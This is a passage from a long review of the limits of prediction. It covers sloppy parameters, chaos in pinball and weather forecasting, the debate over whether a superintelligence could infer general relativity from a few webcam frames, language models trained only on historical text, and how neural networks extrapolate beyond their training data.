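
Fᵢⱼ = (1/σ²) Σ (∂y/∂θᵢ)(∂y/∂θⱼ)

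where the sum runs over all the measurements. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue shows how tightly the data constrain that combination. Researchers call the well-constrained combinations stiff and the others sloppy. In models from fields as different as systems biology and particle accelerator design, the eigenvalues extend over many orders of magnitude and are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so there is no clear boundary between stiff and sloppy. The eigenvalues change with the units of the parameters. Transtrum and colleagues therefore also measure how widely the model's predictions can vary in each direction, which does not depend on units, and find a similar hierarchy.

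For a falling ball, the drag parameter k is sloppy in short drops but important in long ones. At the end of a 0.2-metre drop, a 1% change in g shifts the ball's position by 2 millimetres, while a 1% change in k shifts it by about 0.002 millimetres. After a 100-metre fall, a 1% change in either alters the speed by roughly half a percent. Someone who has only seen short drops would therefore know almost nothing about k, one of the two parameters that determine the speed after a long fall.

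Transtrum and colleagues conclude that a model can predict well even when its parameters are poorly known, as long as the new predictions depend on the same stiff parameter combinations as the old data. They compare such a model to a method of interpolating between observations. Their argument does not cover predictions that depend on a sloppy combination, as many out-of-range predictions do.

The same reasoning helps explain why effective theories work, meaning simpler laws that leave out whatever makes no noticeable difference under certain conditions. Quinn and colleagues picture all the predictions of a full theory as a surface, with simpler theories along its edges, where some parameter has gone to an extreme. Newtonian mechanics is at the edge of relativity where the speed of light, c, is effectively infinite. For a car moving at a speed v of 30 metres per second, the relativistic corrections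 are about (v/c)², or one part in 10¹⁴. No ordinary record of traffic could reveal corrections that small, but they dominate for a particle near the speed of light. Newtonian mechanics could therefore succeed for centuries at everyday speeds despite making large errors near the speed of light.

Quinn and colleagues review proofs that, for a widely used class of models, if the models' predictions are smooth enough, there must be a hierarchy of important and unimportant parameter combinations. Transtrum and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that this hierarchy, known as sloppiness, is why people can understand the universe at all.

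### Variables the sensors leave out

Suppose half the balls in a set of training clips contain water, which makes them bounce badly, and no sensor records which ones. A learner that sees only the fall can discover at best that half the balls bounce badly. More clips make that estimate more precise but don't help the learner predict whether the next ball will bounce badly. If the learner is then used in a warehouse where nine balls in ten contain water, its estimate of one half will also be wrong.

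A learner can sometimes infer the missing variable from earlier observations. If a clip includes an earlier bounce, a learner with a long enough memory can work out whether the ball contains water. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, suggest using a general version of this idea from statistical physics, the Mori–Zwanzig formalism, which replaces the variables left out of a description with a dependence on earlier states and a random term. But a record of ordinary behaviour may not show how a system reacts when something outside it changes. The paper cites simplified climate-like models that were fitted to data with missing variables and failed to reproduce such reactions.

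Most neural networks that forecast weather learn from ERA5, which reconstructs past global weather from observations and a physics-based model on a grid with points about 31 kilometres apart. Individual clouds and gusts are too small to appear in it, and the networks usually receive only some of its variables, at intervals of 6 to 24 hours. As a result, the atmosphere in their training data is less sensitive to small disturbances than the real one.

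### How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted

In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow roughly exponentially. If they grow at a rate L, an initial error e₀ reaches the largest tolerable error a after a time

T = (1/L) ln(a/e₀)

This is the prediction horizon. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in the precision of the starting measurement extends the horizon by the same amount, 2.3/L.

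In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) analyses a ball bouncing between three round disks. Each disk has radius R, and the gap between any two is D. If two paths approach a disk a small distance x apart, they hit its surface at points separated by an angle of at least x/R. Reflection doubles this angle, so the paths are at least 2Dx/R apart when they reach the next disk. With a radius of 2 centimetres and a gap of 5, the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, enough to turn a direct hit into a miss.

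With a more realistic initial error of 0.1 millimetres, a prediction stays within 2 centimetres for about three bounces. Making the measurement a million times more precise, down to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces. Heninger assumes perfectly elastic collisions, no friction and an exactly known velocity. Errors in any of these assumptions would make the prediction fail even sooner.

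Heninger treats atomic precision as a limit in principle, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less certain its velocity must be. This limit seems too strict for an 80-gram steel ball. The uncertainty principle would allow a starting error of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, although the roughness and vibration of real surfaces would make this unachievable. Even this ten-millionfold improvement would add only ten bounces to the prediction, so the conclusion barely depends on where the physical limit lies.

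Heninger wrote the piece to show that chaos limits even an arbitrarily intelligent predictor. A reply titled *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments of this kind prove too much, since the same logic would apply to humans. The objection does not affect the 12-bounce calculation, but it counts against concluding from it that better prediction is useless. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps where its path is predictable. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's piece, also points out that statistics can remain predictable after individual paths become unpredictable. A player could estimate how often the ball escapes within five bounces, for example, even though nobody can say where it will be after 20.

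Weather forecasters use the same distinction. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a network to predict only the slowly varying parts of the atmosphere and ignore fine detail. They report skill comparable to the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. Long forecasts can also fail because of the model as well as chaos. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine weather networks for a simulated year and found that some produced runaway values, drifted or stopped reproducing the seasons. The stable ones tended to remove noise from their inputs.

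### Does the weather have a fixed horizon?

The formula for T assumes that small errors grow at the same rate as large ones. If the smallest errors grow fastest, as many meteorologists think they do in the atmosphere, better measurements extend the forecast even less. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, two days to reach the medium-sized ones from the next scale down, and half as long again for each smaller step. Even an infinitely small starting error would then spoil the forecast within 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 days. This is the strict meaning of the butterfly effect, and estimates based on it usually put the limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at about two weeks.

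Physics-based weather models show the butterfly effect, but most neural networks that forecast weather do not. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to detail missing from the networks' training data. They tested the idea on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that couples 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, to 256 fast ones. They trained networks of identical design on either all the variables or only the slow ones, at three time intervals. The networks trained on all the variables reproduced something like the butterfly effect, while those trained on only the slow variables at the longest interval did not. In the latter networks, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly, and forecasts of those variables were about seven times more accurate.

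The published versions of Pangu-Weather, a weather network, showed a similar trade-off. The version that advances the weather by 24 hours at a time remained useful for 9.3 days. The version that advances it by one hour remained useful for only 2.0 days, but its error growth was more butterfly-like. This comparison is harder to interpret because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, and each step can add error. Still, the Lorenz experiments show that leaving out variables can improve a forecast while making the learned model misrepresent how errors grow.

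The strongest recent challenge to the two-week limit comes from Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, a weather network from Google DeepMind, to look for starting states that would have produced accurate forecasts. After each run, they compared the forecast with the actual weather, calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this over gradually longer periods. For 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the ten-day error by 86% on average and by at least 77% every time. In 61 cases run with more precise arithmetic, the forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days, and some skill was detectable until day 33. The changes to the starting state were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the current weather.

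Vonich and Hakim chose these starting states in hindsight, by checking them against the weather that followed, which a forecaster cannot do in advance. They claim only that such states exist, and take this as evidence that the large-scale atmosphere is predictable for longer than people thought. The adjustments may instead have compensated for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting states into Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of that gap may come from converting the data between the two networks, but they accept that part of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

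They also checked whether GraphCast scored well by blurring its forecasts, and found that for most variables the optimised forecasts varied about as much as the real weather. The procedure may also have exploited quirks of the network, much as tiny changes to a photograph can fool an image classifier. As evidence against this, they note that the average adjustment formed a physically plausible pattern, a stronger tropical circulation. But they did not run the starting states in a physics-based model, and GraphCast lacks the rapid growth of small errors that is supposed to cause the two-week limit. They suggest that small-scale errors may have little effect on large-scale weather. If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, the slow error growth could instead come from what is missing in the training data.

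A follow-up study weakened the case for a longer limit. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself, again using hindsight. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state and 80% for adjusting both. A correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers cut the error at day ten by 71%. It was therefore impossible to tell from forecast errors alone whether the fault lay in the starting state or in the model, an identifiability problem like the one with the ball's mass and drag coefficient. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit in the atmosphere, because they cannot tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins.

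They then allowed the procedure to change the starting state only if the change also improved the forecast of a second network, Pangu-Weather. Otherwise, the procedure had to adjust GraphCast itself. The resulting starting states reduced the error by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather, compared with 79% and 14% without this rule. The closer agreement suggests that more of the remaining change corrects the estimate of the weather itself. However, both networks learned from ERA5 and may share its errors, so confirming the corrections would require independent observations.

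## How much an ideal reasoner could infer from a few observations

Noise and hidden variables limit what any learner can get from its sensors, but Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that a perfect reasoner could infer far more from its readings than people expect. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, makes the case through a story. In a world where the average IQ is 140, flickering stars transmit a picture of 4,194,304 bits, one bit per second, and another picture ten years later. From a handful of these pictures, people work out much of the physics of the senders' universe, which has five dimensions of space. Yudkowsky also claims that in our own world, a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple.

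General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which matter curves space and time. A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data. Yudkowsky says that after three video frames, such a reasoner would be directly considering general relativity, though it might prefer Newtonian mechanics. He says a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

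Solomonoff's predictor gives every computable law some weight from the start, so the theory would be under consideration even before the first frame. The claim is interesting only if "consideration" means something more, for instance that a reasoner with limited time would test the theory.

The argument has three premises. The first is that the laws of physics are short, and the second is that a few frames contain enough information to pick them out. By Yudkowsky's rule, we can expect each extra bit to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, has about 7.4 million bits. One participant in the later debate guessed that general relativity would fit in less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, so about a thousandth of a frame would be enough if every bit achieved that maximum. The third premise is that the reasoner can search through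 enough hypotheses to find the right one. Yudkowsky points out that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it.

Yudkowsky also states two limits on the second premise. Repeated information counts only once, and a reasoner learns nothing about a quantity from a bit that is uncorrelated with it across the worlds the reasoner thinks possible. Most of the later dispute is about whether the pixels in a clip of an apple are correlated with the laws of gravity.

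### What three frames measure

The most detailed reply is *could a superintelligence deduce* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal. titotal argues against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's, reading him to mean that Newton's law of gravity would be near the top of the reasoner's list after three frames, and that general relativity would have a decently high probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. titotal accepts that other readings are possible, but objects that writing down a theory is not the same as deducing it.

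The reply concedes that the laws of physics are short and that the first image rules out a huge number of possible worlds. If the apple has turned slightly by the second image, the reasoner could work out that it is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third image shows that motion can speed up. But the gains soon shrink, because the twenty-first frame of a steady fall adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

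Three frames of a falling apple reveal little about gravity. At 30 frames per second, an apple released at the first frame is half a centimetre lower in the second and 2.2 centimetres lower in the third. If each position is accurate to a millimetre, the acceleration calculated from all three is accurate to about 22%. Under Newton's law, the pull weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre. Over 2.2 centimetres the pull changes by seven parts in a billion, which shifts the apple in the third frame by a quarter of the width of an atom. Detecting that shift would take about six million billion clips, even if nothing else disturbed the apple and the reasoner knew the initial pull exactly.

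A rule that objects accelerate downwards at a constant rate therefore fits the frames as well as Newton's law does, and it is shorter. titotal suggests that such a rule could hold because the ground pushes or pulls on everything equally, because objects have an unseen property like electric charge, or because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. Even a reasoner that guessed masses attract each other could not tell whether the force falls with the square of the distance, with its cube, or not at all.

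Two apples falling side by side would make Newton's theory of gravity look even less likely, since they visibly accelerate downwards but not towards each other. titotal calculates the attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart. The acceleration in the post is about ten times too low, but with the correct value each apple would still move only 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than this attraction does. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

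A webcam is even less able to capture the evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38), and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. The blade of grass doesn't help either, because its shape depends on its weight, density and internal structure, none of which the reasoner knows.

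Under Bayes' rule, the relative probability of two theories changes only if one predicted the data better than the other. Suppose general relativity takes 1,000 more bits to write down than the constant-acceleration rule, and both predict the apple's fall equally well. With Solomonoff's weighting, general relativity would be 2^1000 times less likely than the simpler rule both before the first frame and after the third. The reasoner might already be considering general relativity, but the apple's fall would give it no evidence for that theory over the simpler rule.

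### Is general relativity a simple theory?

In the discussion of the post, one commenter disputed that Newton's theory should be favored at the outset. The commenter argued that Newton's law takes fewer symbols only if the reader assumes flat space, and a reasoner that knew the mathematics of curved spaces as well as we know ordinary geometry might not assume it. titotal had also argued that Newton's theory is easier to simulate. The commenter replied that ease of simulation is separate from brevity, because some very short equations are extremely hard to solve.

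titotal gave some ground. For someone who knew everything Einstein knew about electromagnetism and the speed of light, general relativity could count as the simpler theory, but the webcam reasoner knows none of that. *The Coherence Principle* (2026), which proposes giving new theories more credit when they fit the structure of established ones, supports the same distinction. Judged against the physics of 1900, general relativity would have looked very unlikely, since it abolishes absolute simultaneity and makes space itself curved and changeable. By 1915 physicists had accepted special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time without gravity, and the same principle favoured general relativity over Newton's.

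The premise about simplicity is literally true, since the equations are short, but it isn't enough to support the argument. Whether the search reaches general relativity before Newton's theory depends on evidence from outside the clip. For describing the fall alone, the constant-acceleration rule is shorter than either theory.

### The rest of the picture

A better reply to titotal is that the apple's fall is only a tiny part of the data. Shading reveals the apple's shape and the direction of the light. Water drops on its skin bend light, and its colours depend on what it is made of. One commenter suggested that the reasoner would probably reach relativity by studying light rather than gravity, working from optical effects to the laws of electromagnetism, then to special relativity, and then to general relativity.

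This reply concerns the premise about data, and titotal's arithmetic does leave out nearly all of the pixels. But a webcam is a poor instrument for studying light because it records only three totals per pixel, for red, green and blue, and many different spectra produce the same three numbers. Detecting the fine dark lines in a spectrum that reveal which atoms are present normally requires dedicated equipment. Most commenters who thought the colours might contain clues to quantum physics did not claim that the colours contained clues to gravity.

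Another reply treats the existence of apples as evidence. In a world with only Newtonian mechanics there would be no chemistry, and so no apples, no grass and nobody to build a camera. A reasoner that could work out which laws lead to living things might therefore reject Newton's theory without measuring anything. titotal had anticipated this kind of argument by using two computer-generated pictures in the post, made by programs that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Defenders replied that somebody had still made the pictures, and that this is evidence too. Their reply may be sound for a reasoner with infinite computing power, which Yudkowsky imagines simulating every simple universe to see which ones contain an Earth. But it depends almost entirely on that premise, and no physical machine could carry out the search.

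The 8,000-bit estimate also leaves out the information needed to get from a law of physics to a prediction of pixels. The hypothesis must specify that there is a camera, where it points, and that an apple is in front of it. One defender of Yudkowsky's position allowed a megabyte for these details. An uncompressed webcam frame is slightly smaller than that, and successive frames are mostly repetition, so a hypothesis that simply stores the pictures could be shorter than one that explains them.

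This difficulty shrinks as the recording gets longer, because the reasoner has to account for the details only once and can use them for every later frame. The same commenter suggested that a gigabyte of video showing a forest with ground and sky might be enough. This is much more plausible than the claim about three frames, but the extra footage has to show something new. For example, a gigabyte of video of apples falling indoors would not make it any clearer how gravity depends on distance.

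Yudkowsky's story fits this better than his remark about the apple does. After the first picture, two theories remain, and people work for ten years without being able to decide between them. The first 128 bits of the second picture rule one of them out. The third picture, which shows how motion changes over time, forces a major revision of the other.

### Language models with a historical cutoff

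Nobody can build the ideal reasoner, but researchers have begun to build language models trained only on text written by a certain date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed using one to test for human-level AI. As The News International's *New AGI benchmark* reports from a February 2026 summit, he would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

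Such a model would have far more information than three frames, including special relativity and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, so the test is mainly whether it can invent the right hypothesis. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that a language model could, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. He argues that such systems learn from errors in their predictions, and in 1911 Newton's theory made almost none. Astronomers had explained Mercury's orbit by proposing a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, and he expects a language model to do the same. Zahavy thinks a model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but not arrive at the assumptions themselves, which he credits to Einstein's ability to imagine how free fall would feel.

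Einstein realized that a person in a closed elevator cannot tell gravity from acceleration. titotal uses the same ambiguity, in the example of an accelerating spaceship, to argue that the frames cannot identify the cause of the fall. Einstein made it the starting point of a new theory, but he could use it only because he already had special relativity and knew from experiment that heavy and light objects fall alike.

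*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) uses the example of Max Planck, who in 1900 faced a direct contradiction between classical physics and measurements of the light from hot objects. In this case, unlike the previous one, a learner that responds to errors would have had a large error to respond to, but it would still have had to propose a possibility that the old theory did not contain.

The largest historical model whose makers have described it in detail is talkie, which has 13 billion adjustable numbers. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text from before 1931. Their paper, *Introducing talkie*, raises Hassabis's question but does not report putting it to the model. They instead tested whether talkie could learn the programming language Python, which did not exist until decades later, from a few examples in the prompt. The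 correct programs it wrote were all either one line long or small changes to an example. In one case, they gave it a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

Later text in the training data could ruin a test of this kind. Old books have modern introductions and footnotes, catalogues contain wrong dates, and software for transcribing scans can insert modern facts. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but their model, talkie, still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. They also used present-day AI models to train it for conversation, which they acknowledge affects its behavior.

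Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took stricter precautions. They trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, after removing library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes. They taught it to answer questions using only answers whose words came from a historical passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the". A present-day model wrote the first thousand questions, which people then checked. The model still learned some facts from after 1913. Luo and colleagues traced its knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to periodicals that the catalogue had dated by their first issue.

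Each model was tested for leaks with questions about events before and after its cutoff. The best question-answering version of TypewriterLM gave a correct account and the right year for 6.2% of earlier events and 0.1% of later ones. Talkie's conversational version did so for 34.5% and 0.0%, although it showed some knowledge of 0.9% of later events when the year did not have to be right. The low rates for later events are weaker evidence against leaks than they appear, because a model that recalls only 6% of what it was supposed to learn would also fail to recall most of what leaked in.

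Another check measures how improbable descriptions of events are under a model, which should increase for events after the cutoff. It increased for both models, but *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model, found a similar rise in models whose training texts did not stop at the date in question, so the rise is weak evidence of a clean cutoff.

Researchers also cannot avoid the problem by disguising the physics in a question to a modern model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a model which of two theories in a historical episode reinterpreted the existing physics. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% with the names replaced, where guessing would give 50%. Even with the names replaced, it identified relativity every time, because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. *Testing Frontier Large Language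 Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) instead invents worlds with different physics.

If one of today's historical models failed Hassabis's test, we would learn little about how much could be inferred from the evidence available in 1911, because these models are weak. On an easy set of multiple-choice school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43% and talkie 56%, while a small modern model scored 77%. *GPT-1905*, whose training data stops just before special relativity, is less than half the size of TypewriterLM. We would learn more from a success, but only if the researchers could show that no account of relativity had leaked into the training data.

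### Can intelligence replace experiments?

Yudkowsky argues more broadly that people confuse having a limit with having a low limit. In his view, scientists extract only a small part of the information in their data, so a better reasoner could learn much more from the same observations. He would bet against any real system getting close to the theoretical maximum, though. titotal agrees that an AI could have discovered the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same information, but thinks it would still have needed the experiments that isolated one variable at a time.

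Others have argued for a bottleneck without using the apple example. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), AI Impacts bases this argument on chaos, the limit that Heninger illustrated with pinball. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, lists a shortage of data among the factors that can limit even very intelligent systems, along with the slowness of the physical world, the complexity of some systems, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics. His example of a data shortage is particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He expects intelligent systems to find ways around some of these limits in time.

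Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that physicists already have several mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity, the attempt to combine general relativity with quantum theory, but no experiment to determine which, if any, is correct. An AI could add another framework, perhaps a better one, but a consistent theory may still not describe our universe.

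These examples count against the idea that intelligence can replace data altogether, but a more intelligent researcher might still need fewer experiments than people have needed. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that major advances in physics have often begun when data were scarce or misunderstood, and that current AI lacks the ability to ask the right questions and devise tests for the answers. A good question can greatly reduce the data needed to learn something, such as how gravity depends on distance. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple is, and its acceleration towards the Earth is about 3,600 times smaller than the apple's, as an inverse-square law predicts. Newton made this comparison, which reveals more about how gravity changes with distance than six million billion clips of an apple could. But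 he needed the Moon's distance and orbital period, which astronomers had to measure.

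## How neural networks predict beyond their training range

Training adjusts a neural network until its outputs fit the examples. Outside the range of those examples, the outputs are a by-product of that fit, and their form depends on the network's architecture, meaning the kinds of units it has and how they connect.

How neural networks predict beyond their training range is easiest to see in networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a network with one layer of these units, the output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, so its graph consists of straight pieces, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off.

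Suppose such a network has to predict how far a ball has fallen from the time since its release, and air resistance is negligible. If the time t is in tenths of a second and the distance d is in units of 4.9 centimetres, the law is the parabola d = t². The training data cover the first 0.3 seconds. A network with three units can compute

d = max(0, t) + 2 max(0, t − 1) + 2 max(0, t − 2)

which is exactly right at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and never more than a quarter of a unit off in between. After 0.3 seconds all three units are on and there are no more bends, so the predicted distance grows by 5 units every tenth of a second. For a fall of one second, the network predicts 44 units, or 2.2 metres. The ball actually falls 100 units, or 4.9 metres.

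Adding units to the network would improve the fit within the training range but would hardly help beyond it. As the fit approaches perfection, the last straight piece approaches the tangent to the parabola at t = 3, so the prediction for one second rises only to 51 units. A unit that switched on at t = 5 could bend the line upwards, but it would not affect the training error, so the data would provide no reason to put it there.

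Straight-line extrapolation can also overshoot. The landing speed √(2gh) rises more and more slowly with height. A network that fitted this formula perfectly for falls of up to 5 centimetres and then continued along the tangent would predict a landing speed of about 100 metres per second after a 10-metre fall, roughly seven times what the formula gives.

A ReLU network has a finite number of units, so its output along any direction can bend only finitely many times before it becomes a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that this straightening begins close to the training data. Their theorem covers two-layer networks in an idealised setting, with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of the output approaches a constant, and the gap between the two shrinks in inverse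 proportion to the distance. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Outside the training range, straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the networks' predictions along each direction. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots.

The networks did extrapolate linear functions, as long as the training data extended in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when some training inputs were always positive or one never varied. Xu and colleagues relate this to misleading correlations in training data. If camels appear only in deserts, the data lack some combinations of features, and the guarantee of linear extrapolation no longer applies.

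A designer can also build the right curve into the network. Two-layer networks whose units squared their inputs extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer ones did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. The designer can instead change the inputs. If the network in the falling-ball example receives t² instead of t, distance becomes a linear function of the input, and a single ReLU can give the right distance at any later time. Xu and colleagues used the same idea in graph neural networks, which apply one small network to each pair of connected objects and combine the results. With suitable inputs and structure, these networks extrapolated on several tasks, including predicting the motion of bodies that attract one another. These methods require someone to know the right curve or search for it.

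### Simulated balls at unfamiliar speeds

Kang and colleagues tested whether larger networks and more data would help video models predict beyond their training range. Their networks are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a video remains. Each network received the first three frames of a clip and generated the other 29. The clips showed a ball moving at constant speed, a ball moving sideways as it fell, or two balls colliding without losing energy.

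In training, the balls had speeds of 1 to 4 and radii of 0.7 to 1.5, in a simulated world 10 units wide. The out-of-range tests used speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6, radii below 0.6 or between 1.5 and 2, or both. The researchers trained networks with 22 million, 90 million and 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. They measured the balls' velocities in the generated frames and averaged how far they were from the true velocities.

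For motion at constant speed, the error within the training range fell from 0.022 for the smallest network and data set to 0.012 for the largest. Even a perfect video would score 0.010, because the measurement is slightly inaccurate. But outside the training range, the largest network's error was 0.427, and scale did not help. As the data grew a hundredfold, the medium-sized network's out-of-range error went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358. An even larger network, with 456 million adjustable numbers, did no better.

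This result is surprising because the law is simple. If a ball moves at constant speed and its last two positions are x₁ and x₂, its next position is 2x₂ − x₁. A network that worked with positions would only have to continue a straight line. These networks instead work with compressed images, in which moving a ball changes many numbers at once. The compression preserved the motion, since compressing and restoring the true videos raised the measured error only from 0.0099 to 0.0105. The failure therefore lies in how the networks used the information they had.

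Kang and colleagues also gave a network the starting state in numbers or words, along with the frames. In the collision task, adding numbers slightly raised the error outside the training range, and adding words raised it much more. They suspect that the extra inputs led the network to fit patterns specific to the training data.

### Copying a similar case

Kang and colleagues describe the networks' predictions as "case-based", meaning a network continues an unfamiliar clip by imitating a similar training clip instead of applying a general rule. In one experiment, the training speeds were all between 1 and 1.25 or between 3.75 and 4. When the opening frames showed a ball moving at a speed in between, the generated ball sped up or slowed down towards one of the two training ranges. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, the network kept the ball at the correct speed.

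A network can therefore still make errors at unfamiliar speeds between its training speeds if no example is close enough. In the collision task, the researchers removed square patches from the grid of starting speeds for the two balls. Errors stayed small in patches surrounded by training examples but were large beyond the outer edge. Bonnasse-Gahot found that, for photographs, closeness to training examples matters more than lying inside their convex hull. This finding fits the first experiment better than the collision task.

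A network trained on clips of balls moving from left to right at speeds of 2.5 to 4 tended to predict that slower balls would speed up. When Kang and colleagues added mirror images of the clips to the training data, the network sometimes predicted that a slow ball would reverse direction after the opening frames. They suggest that it treated a clip of a ball moving the opposite way as the closest match. If so, it was not measuring closeness by velocity, because a ball moving right at speed 1 is nearer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to any ball moving left in the training clips.

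To find out what does count as close, researchers set pairs of attributes against each other. For example, they trained a network on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. In the network's prediction, the ball turned into a blue square. A red square likewise became a red ball, and this pattern held in all 1,400 tests. Similar experiments with other pairs showed that the networks prioritised colour, then size, then velocity, then shape. They kept the higher-priority attribute and changed the other to match the training clips.

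The order probably depends on how much of the image each change affects. Recolouring a ball alters every pixel on it, while turning it into a square mostly alters the corners. Kang and colleagues tested this with blue balls and red rings, since turning a ring into a ball means filling in the hole. The network no longer prioritised colour over shape, and could turn a red ring into either a red ball or a blue ring. The order is therefore not fixed. It was also less strict when size and velocity varied continuously, and the network then usually preserved both.

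### New combinations of familiar objects

The networks did much better on new combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues used scenes in which several objects fall and collide, with 100,000 training videos for each group of four objects. Ten people judged whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics. For a network with 456 million adjustable numbers, the share of implausible videos for groups missing from training fell from 67% after training on six groups to 18% after 30 and 10% after 60. For familiar groups, it stayed at 2% or 3%. A network with 90 million adjustable numbers, trained on all 60 groups, produced implausible videos for 24% of the new groups.

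Kang and colleagues conclude that varied combinations are more useful than a larger number of videos. This is plausible, but the experiment does not separate the two effects, because the number of videos grew from 600,000 to 6 million along with the number of groups. The 10% figure is also not comparable with the speed errors, because the judges gave their first impression of whether a video looked possible, and a video could pass even if the objects ended up in the wrong places.

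Some smaller tests show how the networks combined events. After training on clips in which either a square moved or a ball bounced off a wall, a network correctly generated both at once. In another test, the training clips of bounces did not include the red ball. When the red ball had to bounce after a collision, it sometimes vanished, possibly because the network was copying a bounce clip without a red ball.

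### Large video models and real footage

Commercial video models learn from far more varied material than simulated balls, so Kang and colleagues also tested Stable Video Diffusion, a model trained on internet video. After they trained it further on balls moving at constant speed, its error was 0.05 within the training range and 0.91 outside it, both higher than the errors of their own medium-sized network. They attribute the higher errors partly to the difference between internet video and plain coloured balls, so a fairer test of such models would use real scenes.

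In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues introduce a benchmark called Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 events involving solid objects, liquids, light, heat or magnets, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck blocking the middle. Three cameras recorded each event twice, for a total of 396 eight-second videos. Models were given up to the first three seconds and had to generate the remaining five. For models that accept only a single image, the researchers chose a moment just before the outcome became clear. Most models also received a written description of the scene that did not give away the ending.

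Three of the four measures compare where movement occurs in the generated and real videos. The first divides the area where both videos show movement by the area where either does. If a real ball and a generated ball each cross 100 pixels, and 50 of those pixels are shared, the result is 50/150, or 33%. The second compares these areas frame by frame to check the timing, and the third accounts for how much movement occurs in each place. The fourth is the average squared difference between pixels, and a larger difference lowers the model's score. Motamed and colleagues combine the four into a score on which 100% is the agreement between two real recordings of the same event.

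The best of the eight model versions tested scored 29.5%. A model's score was unrelated to how realistic its videos looked. These models, which include Sora and Runway Gen 3, belong to an earlier generation, so their scores don't measure what current video models can do.

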